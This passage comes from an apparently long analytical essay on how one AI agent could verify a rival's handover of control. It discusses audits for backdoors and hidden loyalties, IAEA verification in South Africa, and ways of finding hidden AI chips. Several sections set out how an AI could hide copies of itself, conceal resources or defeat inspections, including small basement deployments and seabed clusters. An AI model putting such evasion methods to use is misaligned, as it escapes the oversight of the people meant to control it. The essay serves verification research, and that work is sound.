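B could apply this method to A' by comparing how easily a copy of A' learns to give its assets to A or to a stranger. The auditor has to guess the behaviour in advance, which is easier for B than for most auditors. But A' would have to let B train the copy, which would expose its plans. Kane and colleagues also haven't yet tested the method in a realistic audit.

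Some tools look for triggers instead. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeats an insult when a message starts with a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The tool ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest without setting off the behaviour, so B would know where to look. Microsoft's scanner doesn't need to know the trigger or the behaviour in advance. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, though 13 is too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 20%.

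Suppose B starts out 90% sure that A has planted something, and that B would recognise a correct finding and never raise a false alarm. A clean result would then leave B with these estimates:

| Audit | Share found | B's estimate after a clean result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loyalty to an unknown person, by text only | 0% | 90% |
| Hardest AuditBench models, average tool | 22% | 88% |
| All AuditBench models, best tool | 58% | 79% |
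| Fixed hidden responses, Microsoft's scanner | 88% | 52% |
| Easier AuditBench models, new honesty tool | 83–91% | 45–60% |

None of these figures comes near the 13% that B could accept in the mutual handover, and the real ones may be worse. An auditor who makes ten guesses will suggest nine or ten hidden behaviours even for an honest model, so B will have to deal with false leads. Researchers also planted these behaviours in small, separate steps of training, which may make them easier to find than something A built in from the start. However, B could combine several audits with access to the training data, and these methods may fail for different reasons.

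### Simple successors and capable ones

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically why simplicity helps. In its game, an attacker starts with an honest function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and alters the function so that it gives the wrong answer on the trigger but almost nowhere else. A defender then sees either the honest function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

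The defender can do this in the time it takes to evaluate the function once, if the function is a decision tree of moderate size (a series of yes-or-no questions leading to an answer) and the inputs are uniformly random. If the function can be any program-like circuit of moderate size, no efficient defence exists, given some standard cryptographic assumptions. The game is also easier for the defender than the real case, where A would choose its own trigger.

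How simple A' can be depends on its job. In the price war, it only has to charge less than its costs until B leaves. A program of a few dozen lines can do that, and B can verify every line. Such a program also has no aims it could share with A. In the shared project, A' has to schedule work, deal with breakdowns and judge whether B is really contributing. That takes a capable model, which nobody can yet verify as thoroughly as a short program.

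A and B can combine the two. A short, verified program could hold the key, as in the guardrail arrangement, and let a capable model request payments within fixed limits, such as only to twelve agreed suppliers and at most $500,000 a week. B would be no surer that the model is honest, but it would have less to lose. If the limits reduced B's possible loss in the mutual handover from 20 to 2, B could accept a 3/(3 + 2), or 60%, probability of a false handover, up from 13%. Several of the audits in the table would then be good enough, at least for the kinds of hidden behaviour they can find.

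The limits can stop A' from making a forbidden payment, but they can't make it do its job well. If A' is loyal to A, it could favour whichever of the twelve suppliers belongs to a friend of A, or run the shared project badly while A's other businesses prosper, and every payment would still pass the check.

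## Undeclared resources and surviving copies of the predecessor

An honest successor still controls only what A gave it. Even if B is satisfied that A has no spare key, no friends on the committee and no hidden command or loyalty inside A', A could still own a second warehouse abroad that it never mentioned, and a copy of A could be running there.

### A list and everything else

If A claims to have handed over forty million dollars and one warehouse, B can check each item. To verify that A has handed over everything it owns, B also has to find out whether A has assets it hasn't mentioned.

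Whether B needs the larger claim depends on the agreement. In the price war, money that A has hidden elsewhere doesn't help A stop A' unless A spends it on bribes, so B mainly has to check what A' holds. A merger like Dai's requires much more, because B gives up all its own resources. If A has held some back, A is the only party outside the merged machine that still has resources to fight with.

B can accept more doubt about a small reserve than a large one because it has less to lose. For example, it can overlook a forgotten bank account but not a second warehouse.

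### True copies and fake ones

Agents that win trust by showing each other their code face an old objection. Nisan, a participant in discussions of the idea, described an agent that displays a cooperative program, wins the other side's trust, and then ignores the program. Freeman's procedure answers this objection by leaving A without resources, but if A has kept a tenth of them, it can still use that tenth to cheat.

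*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) is a series of essays about conflict between AGIs, meaning AI systems with broad, human-level abilities or better. One essay suggests that an AGI could copy itself and let a rival inspect the copy until the rival understands the AGI's commitments. A reader asked how the rival would know that the copy was genuine. One of the essay's authors agreed that the question was important and knew of no research on agents that read each other's code that really discussed it. The authors had assumed that AGIs might find a solution that people can't foresee, but AGIs might also find new ways to deceive each other.

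Another participant suggested that the agent give its rival access to the code on the device it is communicating from. But that device could hold a modified copy while the original, which may be more powerful, runs elsewhere. The rival might have to keep track of every copy, including any that are switched off and set to start on a certain date.

The same participant pointed out that an agent takes a risk by letting a rival read and copy it, especially if no other copies of the agent exist. Even an honest A has a good reason to keep a backup, so B can't conclude from finding one that A meant to cheat.

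If B watches A' being built instead, it doesn't need a true copy of A, but it has to consider what any remaining copy of A could do.

### What a copy without resources can do

A copy of A with no money and no computers of its own is weak, but it still has the skill that made A rich, and it knows A's customers and trade secrets. It also knows the strategy of A' in detail, including any mistakes that B has missed. It may have allies who will lend it money or machines.

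Suppose the copy borrows $10,000 and doubles its money every three months. It will have $160,000 after a year and about $41 million after three. B can ignore the copy if the shared project lasts a year, but not if B has merged with A for good.

A may also have prepared for the handover long before B took an interest. Leskelä warned that an agent could secretly change its surroundings before an inspection, and this is even easier to do with property than with code. Two years before the handover, A could have sold a thousand processors to a friend at a tenth of their value, on the understanding that the friend would return the favour one day. On the day of the handover, A would own exactly what is on its list. B could search everything A owns and find nothing undeclared, because the processors belong to the friend and the promise was never written down.

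### Correct and complete declarations

Arms inspectors have dealt with this problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't secretly use nuclear material for weapons. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of conversations with people who worked on these inspections, recalls a debate in the office of Hans Blix, then the agency's head, which concluded that a correct declaration isn't automatically complete. A declaration is correct if the country has what it lists, and complete if the country also has no undeclared material or activities.

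The distinction became important in South Africa, which had built six nuclear bombs from highly enriched uranium. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in February 1990. By September 1991, technicians had melted down the uranium from the bombs, and South Africa had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. That October, it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and facilities. The list included the uranium from the bombs but, as the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes, did not mention the weapons programme.

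The IAEA's member states asked Blix to verify that the list was complete. The inspectors could weigh and analyse the uranium in front of them, but they also had to work out how much South Africa had ever produced.

An enrichment plant divides natural uranium into an enriched product and a much larger amount of depleted uranium. It doesn't create uranium-235, so apart from losses, the amount that goes in must equal the total in the two outputs. Suppose a plant has taken in 2,800 kilograms of uranium-235, and the enriched product contains 500 kilograms and the depleted uranium 2,300. The outputs add up to the input, so nothing is missing. If inspectors can find only 450 kilograms in the enriched product, somebody may have hidden the other 50.

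The difficulty is measuring the depleted uranium. A 1% error in the 2,300 kilograms is 23 kilograms, which could conceal a good deal of weapons material. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, explains that South Africa had over 270 cylinders of depleted uranium, containing far more uranium-235 than its highly enriched uranium did. Because depleted uranium is worth so little, the plant's staff had never mixed the contents of each cylinder evenly or analysed them accurately enough for this purpose.

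### Fifteen years of records

The inspectors compared the stocks with the plants' operating records, including inputs, outputs, machine running times, and electricity use. An undeclared production run would have required extra uranium and power, so hiding one would have meant falsifying several sets of records consistently.

The inspectors were lucky that many of South Africa's records went back to the mid-1970s, because agreements of this kind required countries to keep records for only five years. They used hand calculators to reconstruct 15 years of operations. Specialists from several countries, including some from the FBI, examined samples of the documents to date them, and all got the same result. One inspector told PNNL that the writers' personal quirks were also convincing, because nobody could have faked them.

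The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (September 1992) reported that the records were consistent with one another and with the declared production, but that the uranium-235 didn't quite balance at either enrichment plant. The inspectors thought poor measurements might explain this, and they found "no evidence" that the list of material or facilities was incomplete.

The inspectors had also asked to see an air force target range at Vastrap, in the Kalahari desert. They found a corrugated metal building, which their hosts described as a store and workshop, took samples, and found no evidence that anyone had tested a nuclear device there. South Africa never carried out a nuclear test, but it had dug two shafts at Vastrap for that purpose. According to Stumpf, it put up a corrugated iron shed over one of them in 1987. This may have been the building the inspectors visited, in which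 case they did not discover the shaft beneath it.

In March 1993 de Klerk told parliament about the bombs. Stumpf argues that South Africa did not have to disclose them earlier, because the treaty applies only from the date a country joins and the IAEA's task covered only materials and facilities. If he is right, a complete list of items can still omit the most important fact about them. B should therefore ask A what it used to own and do, as well as what it owns now.

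One inspector later said that the agency would have had to raise the subject anyway, because South Africa had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor could need. That conclusion isn't in the 1992 report, though, so it may partly be hindsight.

### What the inspectors concluded

After the announcement, South Africa let the inspectors see the weapons facilities and the surviving records. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports 22 missions and more than 150 inspections between November 1991 and September 1993. The inspectors reviewed specific periods of operation again with South African staff, which greatly reduced the discrepancy at the plant that had made the uranium for the bombs. They judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant could have produced about as much highly enriched uranium as South Africa had declared.

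Some questions remained open. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the weapons programme, because the staff regarded it as ordinary metal. The discrepancy at the other plant, which made fuel for power stations, was a lower priority, and work on it continued. The IAEA's statement for 2010, 19 years after the original list, was the first to include South Africa among the countries with no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities.

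South Africa had destroyed most of its secret documents by the day before de Klerk's speech. The inspectors used the remaining ones to check the dismantling, but anyone who kept those papers could have used them to restart the weapons program. So they trucked the papers into the desert and burned them. The inspector who told PNNL about this admitted that there might have been other copies, although South African officials had assured the agency that, for their own security, they had never allowed any.

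IAEA inspectors counted a bomb component as destroyed if nobody could recognise its function or measure its critical dimensions, and if restoring it would be no faster or cheaper than designing or building a new one. They judged the test shafts in a similar way, and watched South Africa fill them with sand and concrete.

B could apply the same standard to a surviving copy of A. Anyone with enough skill and luck can build a forty-million-dollar fortune, and B can't prevent that. B should worry about a copy only to the extent that it would do so faster than a stranger starting from nothing. B can't take away the copy's skill, but it can reduce the copy's advantage by making sure that A' changes every password and warns A's old customers and lenders.

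South Africa was in many ways an easy case. The government cooperated and let inspectors go wherever they asked, and uranium enrichment is a large industrial process that leaves waste, electricity bills and paperwork. The inspectors still took 21 months to reach a cautious conclusion.

B can attempt a similar balance for A's money. If A earned $100 million over ten years and spent $58 million, it should have $42 million, so declared assets of $40 million leave $2 million unexplained. But if A's records of its earnings are accurate only to within 3%, the gap may be an error in the records. B can't do this for copies of A, because copying a program doesn't use anything up, but it can count the computers that a copy would need to run on.

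### Finding hidden computers

Governments may one day want to check that a rival isn't secretly training AI models in breach of an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reviews the options for verifying agreements that cover the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. A country would declare its large data centres and what it uses them for, and inspectors would check that the declaration is correct and complete, as they did in South Africa. The country could do undeclared work on known machines or on hidden ones.

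Baker and colleagues point out that a system of checks is only about as good as its weakest part, because a cheat will exploit that part. If inspectors have a 95% chance of noticing secret work in a known data centre but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden one, a sensible cheat will build a hidden one and face a 20% chance of being caught.

To find hidden machines, inspectors could track chips from the factory until their destruction and check a random sample of them. Suppose A has registered 10,000 chips and secretly moved 500 to another site. If inspectors ask to see 60 chips at random, the chance that at least one is missing is

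1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

If A has moved only ten chips, the chance is about 6%. The register also doesn't cover chips bought before it existed, although inspectors might be able to trace many of them later.

Manufacturers could also build chips that slow down unless they regularly receive a digital permit. These would make a hidden data centre useless for forbidden work, though they wouldn't reveal it. However, Baker and colleagues don't think the security features of current chips are strong enough, and replacing four million of NVIDIA's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

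Inspectors may find it easier to get evidence from people than from chips. Large AI projects involve many staff. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting those at Microsoft. If each accomplice in a secret project has a 5% chance of talking, and they decide independently, a project with 50 accomplices has a 92% chance of being exposed, compared with 14% for a project with three. Inspectors can raise these chances by offering rewards and meeting employees regularly in person. But as AI systems take over more of the work, a cheat needs fewer human accomplices, and if A is an AI, it may need none.

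High electricity use can also point to undeclared chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, and only about 500 data centres in the world have a capacity above 10 megawatts. But the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate more than 100 megawatts, so a government might be able to power a hidden site without using the public grid. The amount of work chips can do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a job that takes 130 megawatts today would take about 32 megawatts in three years and 12 in five.

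The methods differ greatly in what they can find and how soon they could be ready:

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracking chips | Large numbers of missing chips | Fairly simple, but a big administrative task | Older chips and small users |
| Chips that need permits | Nothing, but it blocks forbidden work | Needs much more research | Weak security and older chips |
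| Devices that log data traffic or power use | Secret work in known data centres | Needs research and mass installation | Unknown sites |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Anything that enough people know | Possible within a year | Few or loyal accomplices |
| Satellite images and power-grid analysis | Large sites, especially during construction | Mostly existing technology | Disguised sites with their own power |

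Harack, Trager and colleagues give a similar timetable in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that nobody can yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but that this should be possible after five years of serious effort. They assume that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites, so inspectors would have to cover those too. They also expect governments to learn little about a rival's computing without its cooperation, because satellites and spies can give only a rough picture of its chips and power stations.

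### Under the sea

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines the seabed in detail as a hiding place. It considers a hypothetical cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips, housed in sealed steel containers about 35 metres down and using 150 to 200 megawatts.

All that power turns into heat, but the sea spreads it out. Teague and colleagues calculated that in a current of more than about 0.17 metres per second, the surface would warm by less than 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. Most open coastal waters move faster than that, so satellites with heat sensors would probably not detect the warming unless the site was in shallow or calm water.

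The cluster would also hum, because its transformers vibrate at twice the frequency of the electricity supply. A floating microphone could probably pick this up from 5 to 20 kilometres away. A country's territorial waters extend 22 kilometres from the coast, so an inspector would have to get permission or go in secretly. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency, so the sound alone wouldn't identify a data centre.

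Inspectors have a better chance of finding a seabed cluster during its construction. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables that such a cluster needs. Satellites can follow these ships and watch the few shipyards that can build the containers. Repairs could also reveal the site. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Many such faults need somebody to unplug and clean a connector, which is very hard on the seabed.

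Teague and colleagues therefore think a cheat would be more likely to build underground or in what looks like an ordinary factory. They also note that if a country laid the cables before inspections began, inspectors would have missed their best opportunity. A could similarly prepare its hiding place before it first contacted B.

### One copy in a basement

All these estimates concern clusters large enough to train an advanced model, but running an existing copy of A takes far less hardware. If the copy fits on eight H100 chips, it draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a powerful electric shower. It doesn't need a construction site or a staff, and a chip register might exempt anyone with so few chips.

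Baker and colleagues accept that such small deployments could escape most of their methods. Power sensors aren't precise enough to detect them, and too few people would know about them for interviews to help. Special chips might be able to contain a model by keeping every copy encrypted so that only chips of the same kind can decrypt it. This could protect A' from theft if its builders used such chips from the start. It wouldn't help with A, which may have existed for years as ordinary files that anyone with access could copy.

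B may never find a copy running on eight chips in a basement, but the copy would have to grow to challenge A'. If it doubles its hardware every three months, it will take two and a half years to reach about 8,000 chips. By then it will be buying chips in bulk and using about 10 megawatts, and the methods for finding large clusters may begin to work. The copy could avoid this by renting computers from many companies under different names, in which case B would need those companies to check their customers' identities.
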